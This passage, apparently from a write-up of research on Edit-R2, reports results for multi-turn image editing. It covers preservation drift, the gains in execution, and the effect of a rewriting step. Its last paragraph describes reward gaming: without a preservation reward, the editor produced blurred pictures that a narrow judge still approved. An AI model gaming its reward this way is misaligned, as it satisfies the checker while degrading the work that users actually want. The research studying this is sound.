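|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, no training | 89.1 | 85.3 | 79.9 | 50.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 82.5 | 72.3 | 55.2% |
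| Rewriting added | 88.9 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 56.5% |
| Complete Edit-R2 | 88.6 | 84.3 | 78.5 | 58.6% |

Edit-R2 didn't reduce drift, as preservation fell by about 10 points between the first and third edits, slightly more than in the untrained model. But execution improved. Multiplying the success rates for the three edits suggests that Edit-R2 carried out all three instructions in about 20% of sessions, compared with 11% for BAGEL. A loss of 1.4 points of preservation seems modest for that improvement.

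The ordinary version shows why drift is hard to prevent with a reward alone. Its preservation after the third edit was 7.6 points lower than the untrained model's, even though training used the comparison with the original photograph. Adding the rewriting step recovered most of the loss, probably because an editor that can't identify which object "it" refers to may change the wrong one, which lowers preservation however strongly the reward penalizes unwanted changes.

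The preservation reward was still useful. When Ye and colleagues removed it and rewarded only the other two scores, the editor began producing blurred, noisy pictures. A judge that checks only whether a bench is now purple can approve a picture even if everything in it, including the bench, has lost detail.
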